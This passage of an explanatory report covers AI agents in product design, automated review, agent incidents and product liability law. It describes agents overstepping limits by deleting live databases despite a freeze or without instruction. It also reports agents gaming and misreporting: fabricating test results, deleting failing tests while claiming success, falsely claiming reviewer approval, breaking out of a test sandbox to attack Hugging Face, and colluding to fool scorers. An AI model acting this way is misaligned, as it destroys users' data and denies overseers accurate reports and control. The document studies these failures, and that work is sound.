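Their slogan is stronger than the evidence supports because it combines two different effects. Long approval sessions tire people, but they can recover with rest. People who do less design work also lose practice, which rest does not restore. Neither effect shows that careful review is harmful in itself, and one of the GKN engineers came to understand the task by supervising it in small steps.

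Oversight can also start before there is anything to review. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers begin overseeing an agent when they configure it and plan its work. An engineer who rejects a bad plan for a handle has fewer drawings to check later. But Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time, but an agent can depart from its plan, and faulty code can pass its tests.

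### Letting AI do the checking

Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The same idea applies to products. In the invented example, the agents produced more flawed changes in total, which increased the need for oversight, while the reviewers found a smaller share of the flaws.

AI can also narrow this gap. It can take over routine work and so give engineers more time for review, though a company may prefer that they use the time to develop more products. Agents leave detailed records of their work, and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept. Most importantly, AI can do some of the checking, and because an AI reviewer never gets tired and costs little, it could keep up with eight times as much code.

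An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it can be accepted. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. Anthropic was assessing its own tool and gives no figure for false alarms. The result is still useful, because the company's earlier checks had missed all of these bugs. If a similar tool caught a third of the 240 flaws that got past reviewers at the example company, 160 would remain, still eight times as many as before that company used agents.

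Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on a larger scale. The researchers, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, collected 1,000 past changes to open-source software, each with a bug that people later confirmed. They gave each change to an AI reviewer without telling it about the bug, and counted the bug as caught if it appeared among the reviewer's five most serious comments.

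The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs. A version with Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, had caught 47.7%. The Opus 5 version caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the change was merged, and 64.2% of those that people discovered only afterwards. These figures can't be used to judge whether AI or people are better at review, because human reviewers had by definition caught every bug in the first group and none in the second.

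AI reviewers scored up to 25.5% lower on 800 changes to a large company's private code, where more of the bugs depended on knowledge of the wider project. They also did worse on large, mixed changes and on bugs that required reasoning about distant parts of the code. Human reviewers could concentrate on those cases, but people find them difficult too.

An AI reviewer does not necessarily make people better at review. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The reviews increased the number of minor problems the developers found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved no time. The AI comments had drawn their attention to other parts of the code. Mitchell and colleagues' advice on recording one's own judgement implies that a company may get more from an AI reviewer if people examine the design before reading the AI's comments.

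### When the checker has the same blind spots

A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. Suppose a person catches 40% of flaws and an AI reviewer catches 60%. If their mistakes are independent, 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, of flaws get past both. If the AI reviewer catches everything the person does, the person adds nothing and 40% get through. If they catch entirely different flaws, none get through. A company can't tell which case it is in from the two catch rates alone.

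The checker's independence from the designer also matters, because a model that checks its own design may repeat its own misreadings, as with Redwood's tests. Anthropic's test does not show how often Claude would catch mistakes in code that Claude wrote, because Anthropic describes the bugs as mistakes by its engineers.

Using a different model for the check should help, but two models can still miss the same error if they receive the same incomplete information. For example, a checker that never sees a correction to a supplier's load file cannot notice that the designer left it out. The designer can also mislead the checker. Yang and colleagues found cases in which AI reviewers relied on incorrect descriptions or comments accompanying the code. A company could have the checker examine the design before reading the designer's explanation.

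A reviewer can notice a problem and still approve the work. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), AI models reviewed proposed fixes that looked plausible but were wrong. One version of Claude Haiku, a small model, accepted 28 of them, although it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. A company that reads only the verdict would miss these warnings. Some apparent false alarms were also useful, because 18 of 27 rejections of fixes that counted as correct pointed to a real defect that was also in the official fix.

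AI reviewers may more generally struggle to notice what is missing. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied reviews of instruction files, the documents that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Almost a quarter of human comments concerned missing content, compared with 5% of AI comments, which more often dealt with formatting. In 109 of the 139 cases where people and AI reviewed the same AI-written file, people raised a concern that the AI had missed. Three AI reviewers given the full project reproduced only 1% to 4% of 1,912 concerns that people had raised.

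Those percentages somewhat exaggerate the weakness, because reviewers can reasonably raise different concerns about the same file. For this reason, Yang and colleagues used confirmed bugs as the standard instead of human comments. Instruction files are also not code, and there is often no test that shows whether one is complete.

If a kettle's specification leaves out steam, neither an AI reviewer nor a person who only compares the kettle with the specification will find a problem with steam. To find it, someone has to fill the kettle, boil it and pour.

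## What has gone wrong when agents' work went into use?

The best-documented failures involve software, because a coding agent can often change a live product directly. Sometimes the agent makes a plain error, such as confusing two databases, or misreads its goal and does something nobody asked for. A company may also give the agent more access than it needs, so that a small mistake does great damage. An agent can also produce work that passes its test without doing the job. Most failures combine several of these problems.

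### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a web app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes programs from ordinary written instructions. He had worked with the agent for nine days, and both the app and its database ran on Replit, according to an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Lemkin then declared a freeze, which barred any changes to the live product, but the agent deleted the live database. It held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported.

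When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without permission. It also fabricated test results and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data, according to AI Incident Database's *SaaStr*. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that returns an app and its database to an earlier state. The blogger Vanlightly writes that Lemkin tried the rollback despite the agent's advice and got the data back.

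The freeze was only an instruction to the agent. Nothing locked the database, so its safety depended on the agent following that instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced afterwards that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. An agent that can reach only the development database cannot delete the live one, even if it misunderstands its instructions.

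### Nine seconds at PocketOS

A case from late April 2026 is better documented, because the company hosting the deleted database published its own account. The database belonged to PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. PocketOS's coding agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the product used for testing.

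The agent ran into a problem with its login details. In an unrelated file it found a token, which works like a password, for PocketOS's account with the hosting company Railway. It used the token to delete a storage volume that held the live data, according to VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*. Nobody had told it to delete a database. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab describes the deletion as what the agent took to be a reasonable step towards fixing something else.

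Abdelwahab also admits weaknesses on Railway's side. The company offers tokens that work for a single project, but this one gave access to the whole account, and the page for creating tokens did not make the difference obvious. A person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same command sent by a program took effect immediately. The command also made the backups appear to be gone.

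In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes a 30-hour crisis. Particle.news' *PocketOS Data Restored After AI Agent Wipe* reports that PocketOS's customers temporarily lost recent reservations and that PocketOS's staff rebuilt records from payment receipts and emails. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware reported. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs too, and delays deleting the backups.

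Crane stresses that the agent "confessed in writing", and the Replit agent made a similar admission. Such confessions are weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model writes them afterwards in response to a question. The Replit agent's claim about the rollback shows that its statements about its own actions can be false. Railway's record of the command it received and the token used is much more reliable.

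### Two disputes at Amazon

Amazon disputes press reports about its own failures. The first failure, in December 2025, involved Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon makes and sells. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says the Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, reported a 13-hour interruption after engineers let the agent fix an issue without intervention. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* adds that Kiro reportedly chose to "delete and re-create the environment" it was working on.

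Amazon attributes the interruption to user error. It says someone had misconfigured a role, the set of permissions that determines what a user or tool may do, and that the same error could have happened with any tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected its cloud division, AWS. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

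The two accounts of the December incident conflict less than the headlines suggest. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, as quoted in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand. But few engineers would do that to fix a minor problem, and if agents choose drastic repairs more readily than people do, they make badly configured permissions more dangerous.

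The second dispute concerns several outages of Amazon's online shop within one week in March 2026. The worst lasted six hours and kept customers from checking out or seeing prices, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. An internal document that Amazon prepared for a meeting first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months, but the phrase was deleted before the meeting. Fortune (2026) attributes this to the Financial Times, which saw both versions.

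Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. Similarly, the agent's final check at GKN Aerospace missed a correction that was not in the document it was using. Automation bias may also have led the Amazon engineer to trust the advice.

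Amazon lost about 120,000 orders in the early March incidents, according to the news aggregator Particle.news. Amazon does not say which outage involved the AI tool, so outsiders cannot tell how many of those losses to attribute to it. Particle.news also reports that Amazon temporarily required two people to review each code change to its most important services. Amazon denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI, which is consistent with that report if the review rule applied to all engineers.

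### Small errors and broad permissions

Some failures were simple mistakes. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, a Russian news article, that in July 2026 an agent using Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test database and destroyed it, and that the backups restored only part of the data. Another agent deleted 48,000 files because it mishandled Windows junctions, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. A junction makes a folder stored in one place appear in another, so a program that empties the folder where it appears can delete the original files.

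People have made both mistakes for decades, but an agent works faster, and a person may stop after losing one file instead of losing all 48,000.

At PocketOS, by contrast, the command did what it was supposed to do, but the decision to delete anything was a mistake. The Replit case is harder to classify because the order to change nothing was very clear.

Broad permissions made the damage possible at Replit and PocketOS and, by Amazon's account, in the Kiro incident. A company can therefore reduce such damage by limiting its agent's permissions, even without knowing what the agent will do wrong. A token limited to the staging project would have protected PocketOS's live data from a typing error, a misread goal or a thief. Narrower permissions would not have helped in the outdated wiki incident, where an engineer acted on bad advice and was presumably authorized to make the change.

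All these failures destroyed data or interrupted a service. The same can happen to products other than software. In October 2026, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television series weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*). As in the other cases, the agent had not designed the product.

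Physical products designed by agents have had little opportunity to fail in use. Of the examples described earlier, Redwood and Frostbite have not been manufactured, and the stent exists only in simulation. Faults in such products may also take longer to appear and be harder to trace to an agent than a missing database. Replit and Railway could restore lost data, but faulty physical products would have to be repaired or replaced, which would probably be more expensive.

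### Passing the test without doing the job

Suppose a company tells an agent to make a kettle handle survive 10,000 simulated lifts. The agent could strengthen the joint, or it could pass the test by lowering the load in the simulation. AI researchers call the second approach reward hacking, or cheating. GPT-6 Astra did something similar when it proposed lengthening a whole stent to reduce the percentage by which it shortened.

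Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and each model's score is the average share of runs in which it cheated. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should not cross.

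In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams share. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Anyone who checked only the free space would have counted this as a success. Gray Swan's definition therefore covers more than rigging a test, and might well include the deletion at PocketOS.

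| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the ranking of the best models is uncertain. The gap between them and the worst is far too large to be chance. Cheating rates also differ greatly between models from the same company. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, so capable agents do not seem bound to cheat often. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

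These percentages do not show how often the same models would cheat in a company's own projects, where there may be fewer opportunities or worse checks. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), Zhang's team at the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 coding sessions from real use. They found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about the same share, for example by falsely claiming that a review agent had approved their work.

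In one session, an agent had to convert a set of tests to a new version of a program. It could not get one test to work, so it deleted that test and reported "Integration Tests Converted" with a green tick. Its reasoning mentioned the deletion, but an engineer who read only the summary would not have known about it. At a rate of 2%, a company running 1,000 sessions a month would get about 20 seriously misleading reports of success.

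Cheating can also harm people uninvolved in the task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for answers to the test, according to the Ukrainian news article *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026). Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents had used an unapproved message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages about ways to fool the automatic scorer.

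Groups of agents may be especially prone to cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before they had seen anyone else's work. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated. On a new problem, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one.

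After an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's attempt to cheat, 34% of agents still cheated, so rejection helped less than one might expect. If a reviewer catches a rigged handle test but leaves it in the shared project files, the next agent may learn from it how to cheat.

### Is AI-written code less secure?

A program can do everything its users want and still be open to attack, so ordinary tests often miss security flaws. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) lists security and release stability among the risks reported in studies of AI-assisted development. The size of the security risk is disputed, and the experiments described earlier gave conflicting results on whether AI help makes code less secure.

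Those experiments tested people working with older assistants, so they are a poor guide to code that today's agents write largely by themselves. The result of a new comparison would also depend on whether it counted flaws per line or per finished feature. Kwa's central estimate from METR's trial was that AI-written code takes 1.83 times as many lines as human code. If both have the same number of flaws per line, a study that counted flaws per line would find no difference, even though each finished feature written by AI would have 83% more flaws.

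Human-written code is also becoming harder to find for comparison. METR had trouble recruiting developers willing to work without AI, and a security study would face the same problem.

### What incidents cannot show

Collections of incidents can show how agents fail, but not how often. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 unverified complaints that users posted online, which a language model sorted into categories. About 43% concern overeager agents, 17% destructive actions and 6% reward hacking, and 3.4% describe severe harm. Users are much more likely to notice a missing database than a test that doesn't show whether the code works, so reward hacking is probably more common than its 6% share suggests.

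METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is more selective, listing 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests, where researchers picked the most interesting cases from a larger number. No agent in the list effectively disabled its monitors or erased its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that had erased its logs might never have made the list. METR also warns that companies may have missed much worse incidents or kept quiet about them.

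Databases can also get the cause wrong. In the OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an AI-written summary of a news report attributes the outages to poorly reviewed AI-generated code and lists AWS among the affected services. Amazon denies both claims. A researcher who counted this entry as a failure of AI-written code would be relying on a disputed account.

Even a perfect list of agents' failures would need to be compared with failures that had other causes. Amazon's largest recent cloud outage, in October 2025, lasted 15 hours and disrupted services such as Snapchat and Venmo. The company blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Engadget also reports that Amazon's managers wanted 80% of staff to use its coding tool every week. If 80% of engineers use an AI tool that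 has no effect on safety, about 80% of the outages that engineers cause will still involve someone who uses it.

Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of successful changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents make 8,000 changes in a month and cause four outages, while its engineers make 1,000 changes and cause one. The agents appear in four times as many incident reports, but each of their changes is half as likely to cause an outage (0.05% against 0.1%). With so few outages, that difference could easily be due to chance. The company's customers still have five outages that month, instead of the one they would have had without the agents' changes.

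## Who is answerable for a product that an agent designed?

A kettle maker enlarges one of its models from 1 litre to 1.7 litres and has an agent redo the stress calculation for the handle joint. The agent takes the load from a file for the old model, so it assumes a full kettle weighs 2 kilograms when the new one weighs 2.7. The real stress on the joint is therefore 35% higher than calculated. The laboratory uses the same load in its lifting test, and the joint passes. An engineer who has several hundred documents to approve that afternoon signs the calculation. A year later the handle comes off, and boiling water burns a customer's arm.

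The customer might blame the engineer, the manufacturer, the company that sold the design software or the developer of the language model inside it. European law is fairly clear that the manufacturer has to compensate the customer, but less clear about whether anyone else has to answer for the mistake.

### Liability without fault in Europe

The main European law is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It covers products that companies place on the EU market from 9 December 2026, while a directive from 1985 still covers older ones. (The original wording left out products from 9 December itself, which a correction in May 2026 fixed.)

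Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the customer has to show that the kettle was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people can rightly expect, but not that anyone was careless. The manufacturer owes the same compensation however carefully it checked the product. The directive's preamble describes liability without fault as the only adequate way to divide the risks of modern technology fairly.

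A manufacturer cannot avoid liability by delegating the design. A company counts as the manufacturer if it has someone else design the product or puts its own name on it. It owes the customer the full amount even if another party's mistake contributed to the accident, and no contract can reduce that amount. The customer's claim is therefore the same whether an employee, an outside firm or an agent calculated the stress.

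The directive also helps customers when the manufacturer is abroad, as with the travel kettles whose seller did not respond to the American regulator. In the EU, a burned customer could claim from the importer or the manufacturer's official representative or, if there is neither, from the company that stored and shipped the kettle. If the customer cannot identify any of these, a shop that fails to name one within a month becomes liable. The same applies to some online marketplaces.

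### What the customer has to prove

The customer must prove the injury, the defect and the link between them, but can do so without knowing that an agent was involved. Courts must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the harm, and a handle that comes off during pouring probably qualifies. They must also presume the link if the harm is typical of the defect, as a burn is here. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

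Proof is harder when a failure is less visible, as with an implant that slowly releases a harmful substance. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. Machine learning is one of the preamble's examples of such complexity, and claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works. These rules matter more for products that contain AI than for those an agent only designed, because an agent's mistake in designing a kettle's handle, for example, does not make the kettle technically complex.

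A claimant with a plausible case can also demand relevant evidence from the manufacturer, which might include the agent's records. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume a defect. But the manufacturer has to disclose only evidence it has, so it might be tempted not to keep detailed records, although it would also lose evidence that could help its defence.

When victims can prove their cases more easily, companies have more reason to check their designs carefully. In a hypothetical example, a thorough review costs €50,000 and lowers the chance of a dangerous defect from 3% to 1%. If the defect would cause €4 million of harm, the review prevents €80,000 of harm on average and is worth its cost. But if victims are compensated for only half of that harm, because some do not sue or cannot prove their case, the review saves the manufacturer only €40,000 on average. Skipping the review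 is then cheaper for the company but worse for society as a whole.

The kettle maker has few defences. It could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but the badly designed joint was weak from the start. Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The manufacturer might argue that the agent's calculation was too complicated for its engineers to follow. This would probably fail, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 1997 that the test is the most advanced accessible knowledge, not what a particular manufacturer knew. Anyone could have discovered the weak joint without following the calculation, by filling a new kettle and lifting it 10,000 times.

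The defence might work better for an agent-designed material that decays after eight years in a way no existing test can predict. But AI could also make the defence harder to use, because a flaw that a widely available AI reviewer would have caught was presumably discoverable.

Each member state must write the directive into its own law and may drop this defence under certain conditions. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reported in an August 2026 update that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their laws and eight other countries had published bills. Nine countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, had chosen to keep the defence, while Finland's bill left it out.

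The directive leaves out many losses. Only people, not companies, can claim under it, and they cannot claim for property they use exclusively for work or for data they use professionally. The car rental companies that temporarily lost reservations when an agent deleted PocketOS's database would have had no claim under the directive. They would have had to rely on their contracts or prove negligence under national law.

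The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made negligence easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. In the podcast interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian politician Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new attempt. The European Parliament is divided over the issue, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The existing product liability directive already covers an exploding charger, whoever designed it, so new rules would matter more for the losses it leaves out.

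### The software supplier and the model's developer

Göpfert and colleagues list another threat to accountability, which is that companies can own software without being liable for it. The new directive reduces this threat by treating software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. But the supplier's liability to the burned customer depends on what it supplied.

| What the supplier provides | Position under the directive |
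|---|---|
| Software that runs inside the kettle | A component. Its maker is liable alongside the kettle maker if it makes the kettle defective |
| A file that directly controls a 3D printer or machine tool | A product. Its maker can be liable if it is defective |
| A stress calculation | Probably information, which is not a product |
| The software that did the calculation | A product, but not a component of the kettle |

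The supplier's liability for the same wrong load could therefore depend on what it sold. If it sold a finished file from which the kettle maker printed the handle, the customer could probably claim from both companies. If it only provided the software, the customer would have to argue that a defect in the software caused the burn, even though an engineer approved the result and another company built the kettle. The directive does not clearly rule out that argument, but a court might well conclude that the kettle, not the software, harmed the customer.

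After compensating the customer, the kettle maker may want to recover the money from the supplier. The directive lets it seek reimbursement under national law if the supplier is also liable to the customer, as the maker of a defective component or printing file might be. A supplier that only provided the design software may not be liable to the customer, and what the kettle maker can recover then depends largely on their contract. Software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability and make users responsible for checking the output. This is partly reasonable, since the kettle maker left the old file where the agent found it. But a supplier with hundreds of customers is better placed to notice that its agent often picks outdated files, and a low cap gives it less reason to fix that.

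The directive treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, but to hold the language model's developer liable, the customer would have to show that the model itself was defective, not just that it made a mistake. If the developer gave the model away as open-source software outside any commercial activity, the directive does not apply to the developer. The kettle maker remains liable in either case.

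### Design defects in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law. It is strict for manufacturing defects, such as a kettle that left the factory with a missing rivet. For design defects, many states require the customer to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which in practice is close to asking whether the manufacturer made a sensible choice. The burned customer could probably show that a slightly thicker joint would have held and added a few cents to the cost.

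Agents may make it easier to prove that a better design was available. An agent that tried 400 joints before choosing one has left a record of 399 alternatives, some of which may have been stronger and only slightly more expensive. The customer's lawyers could demand that record before trial, or use their own agent to produce more alternatives.

American courts have long struggled with whether information can be a defective product. In 1981, a federal appeals court treated an aircraft landing chart as a product after a fatal crash. Ten years later, the same court refused to do so for a mushroom encyclopedia whose readers had eaten poisonous mushrooms. It compared charts to a compass, since both are technical tools, and remarked that software might also be a product if it fails to give the result it was designed for. On that reasoning, a claim against the supplier of the stress software could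 be more likely to succeed in the United States than in Europe. The supplier would still argue that a professional manufacturer should have checked the result.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. A bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025 would classify AI systems as products under federal law.

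A verdict against Tesla is more relevant to the engineer who signed. In August 2025, a Florida jury considered a fatal crash in which a driver using Tesla's Autopilot system was reaching for a dropped phone. It assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver, who was supposed to supervise the system, and one-third to Tesla. Tesla owed about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Under the European directive, Tesla would have had to pay the victims full compensation despite the driver's mistake, and then try to recover part of it from the driver.

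These cases suggest that American courts will look at how a company expected people to supervise its AI, and that a company might have to explain to a jury why it relied on a signature given after a few seconds of review. None of the cases concerned a product that an agent designed.

### Article 14 and the limits of the AI Act

Product liability applies after an accident, whereas a rule in the EU's AI Act aims to prevent one by making human oversight possible. In its current text, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Providers must enable these people to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely and stay aware of automation bias.

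These requirements would suit the kettle engineer, but it is hard to tell when a company has met them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is still no clear standard for judging whether oversight is effective or whether overseers recognise their own automation bias. A warning on the screen might count as compliance, although it would not give the engineer more time.

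The rule does not apply yet either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rule will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI in certain listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

Even then, Article 14 will probably not cover the agent that designed the kettle. Engineering design is not among the listed uses. Article 14 also covers AI systems that are regulated products or safety components of them, but only if the product needs an independent safety assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a safety component is part of the product, which would exclude an agent that works on a company's computers and never reaches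 the customer. The guidelines do not discuss design tools, so this is an inference from a draft, but it follows quite directly from the definition. An ordinary mains kettle also falls under a safety law that is not on the AI Act's list.

The guidelines give AI that adjusts the flame in a household gas appliance as an example of a possible safety component, because a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. Article 14 would not apply to an agent that designed a faulty burner for the same appliance, even though the fault could produce carbon monoxide in every unit sold.

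A reasonable explanation for the difference is that the AI in the appliance keeps making decisions when no engineer is present, whereas people can test a burner before they sell it. Ordinary safety law requires those tests regardless of who designed the burner. But oversight of design agents then depends on the quality of the tests, and a laboratory that copies its test loads from the agent's file can miss the agent's mistake.

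The EU decided to put most of the requirements for machinery and aviation into those industries' own rules. Aviation rules will therefore govern agents like the one at GKN Aerospace more than Article 14 will.

### What an engineer's signature means

In the United States, a licensed engineer may seal a design only if they were in "responsible charge" of it. The model law on which many states base their rules defines this as direct control and personal supervision of the work, so looking over a finished drawing is not enough.

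The collapse of two walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people in 1981, shows how seriously authorities can take this duty. The steel fabricator had proposed replacing each long rod that held up the walkways with two shorter ones. This change doubled the load on a critical connection, but the engineering firm approved the fabricator's drawings without calculating whether the connection would hold. Its engineers later argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections. Missouri still revoked the licences of both the engineer whose seal was on the plans and the project engineer. The courts upheld the decision because the engineers could not delegate their responsibility to the fabricator, and presumably an engineer could not delegate it to an agent either.

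The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers has applied the same idea to AI. In its Case 24-02, a hypothetical engineer used unfamiliar AI drafting software to prepare plans for changes to a groundwater system, reviewed them only briefly because time was short, and submitted them. The plans contained wrong dimensions and lacked safety features that local rules required. The board found it unethical that the engineer had not maintained responsible charge, though it did not object to the use of AI.

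But the kettle engineer probably has no licence to lose. Most American states exempt engineers who design products for a manufacturer from licensing, on the theory that the company is liable for what it sells. Signing the calculation is then an internal company procedure. An employer usually pays for its employees' negligence, so the engineer is more likely to lose their job than to compensate the customer. A self-employed consultant who signed the same calculation could be sued.

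### Aviation and medical devices

Some industries require more than an internal signature. A company that designs aircraft parts in Europe needs official approval of its design organisation, and a second engineer must independently check the documents that show a part is safe. For aircraft software, a company must formally qualify a tool only if the tool replaces a required step and nobody verifies its output. An aviation company can therefore use an agent without proving that it is reliable, but must then rely on human checking, despite its limits.

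Pradas-Gómez and colleagues kept engineers responsible for reviewing the plan and signing off the results in their trial, citing recent policies from aerospace and automotive certification bodies. They also required a record of every model, instruction and tool version, so that an auditor could trace each result to the step that produced it. With such a record, an investigator could have quickly found the wrong file in the kettle case.

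Regulators have recently addressed AI inside products more than AI that designs them. In November 2025, the EU Aviation Safety Agency proposed detailed standards for trustworthy AI, mainly for machine learning in aircraft and aviation operations. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on medical devices that contain AI. The FDA's draft guidance on drugs, published the same month, explained how companies should justify trusting AI that produces evidence about safety or effectiveness, but explicitly excluded AI used to discover drugs.

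That exclusion makes sense if the later tests are good. A clinical trial can show that a drug is harmful no matter how the company found the molecule. The FDA takes a similar approach to medical devices. Under quality rules that took effect in February 2026, manufacturers must verify and validate their designs and validate the software they use in their quality systems. The rules place these duties on the manufacturer but don't require the designer to be a person.

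### An invention without an inventor

American patent law requires a human inventor. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for American patents on a drinks container and a flashing light, and named his AI system DABUS as the only inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court ruled that the word "individual" in the law means a human being, so an AI system cannot be an inventor. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

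The ruling did not settle whether people can patent inventions they make with an AI system. In November 2025, the US patent office replaced its earlier guidance on this question. It now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and asks whether a person formed a definite idea of the complete invention rather than just a general goal. An engineer who sketches a new joint and has an agent work out its dimensions is an inventor. But an engineer who asks for a lighter handle and receives an ingenious joint may not be, in which case nobody can patent the joint.

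Agents added a work-sharing feature to the Frostbite processor without being asked, and that feature might not qualify for a patent if no person had thought of it first. The patent office normally accepts the inventors a company names, so such problems would mostly come up later, when a competitor challenges the patent and asks to see the agent's records.

Göpfert and colleagues worry that agents could undermine the patent system by making invention easy. Patents reward inventors for disclosing something new and not obvious. If anyone can get such ideas from an agent, they argue, the law should offer smaller rewards or require more inventiveness. Otherwise a company could patent hundreds of handle joints that a competitor's agent would have found in an afternoon. They add that a register of inventions might still be useful for helping authorities notice dangerous ones.

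Their argument is strongest where coming up with the idea is the main expense. A drug company also needs patents to recover the cost of clinical trials, and faster discovery does not make trials much cheaper. If the law reduced the rewards of a patent because AI had made molecules easy to find, companies might leave promising ones untested. Requiring more inventiveness for a patent could have the same effect, since a molecule that is obvious to an agent can still be very expensive to test.

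### Many hands and one signature

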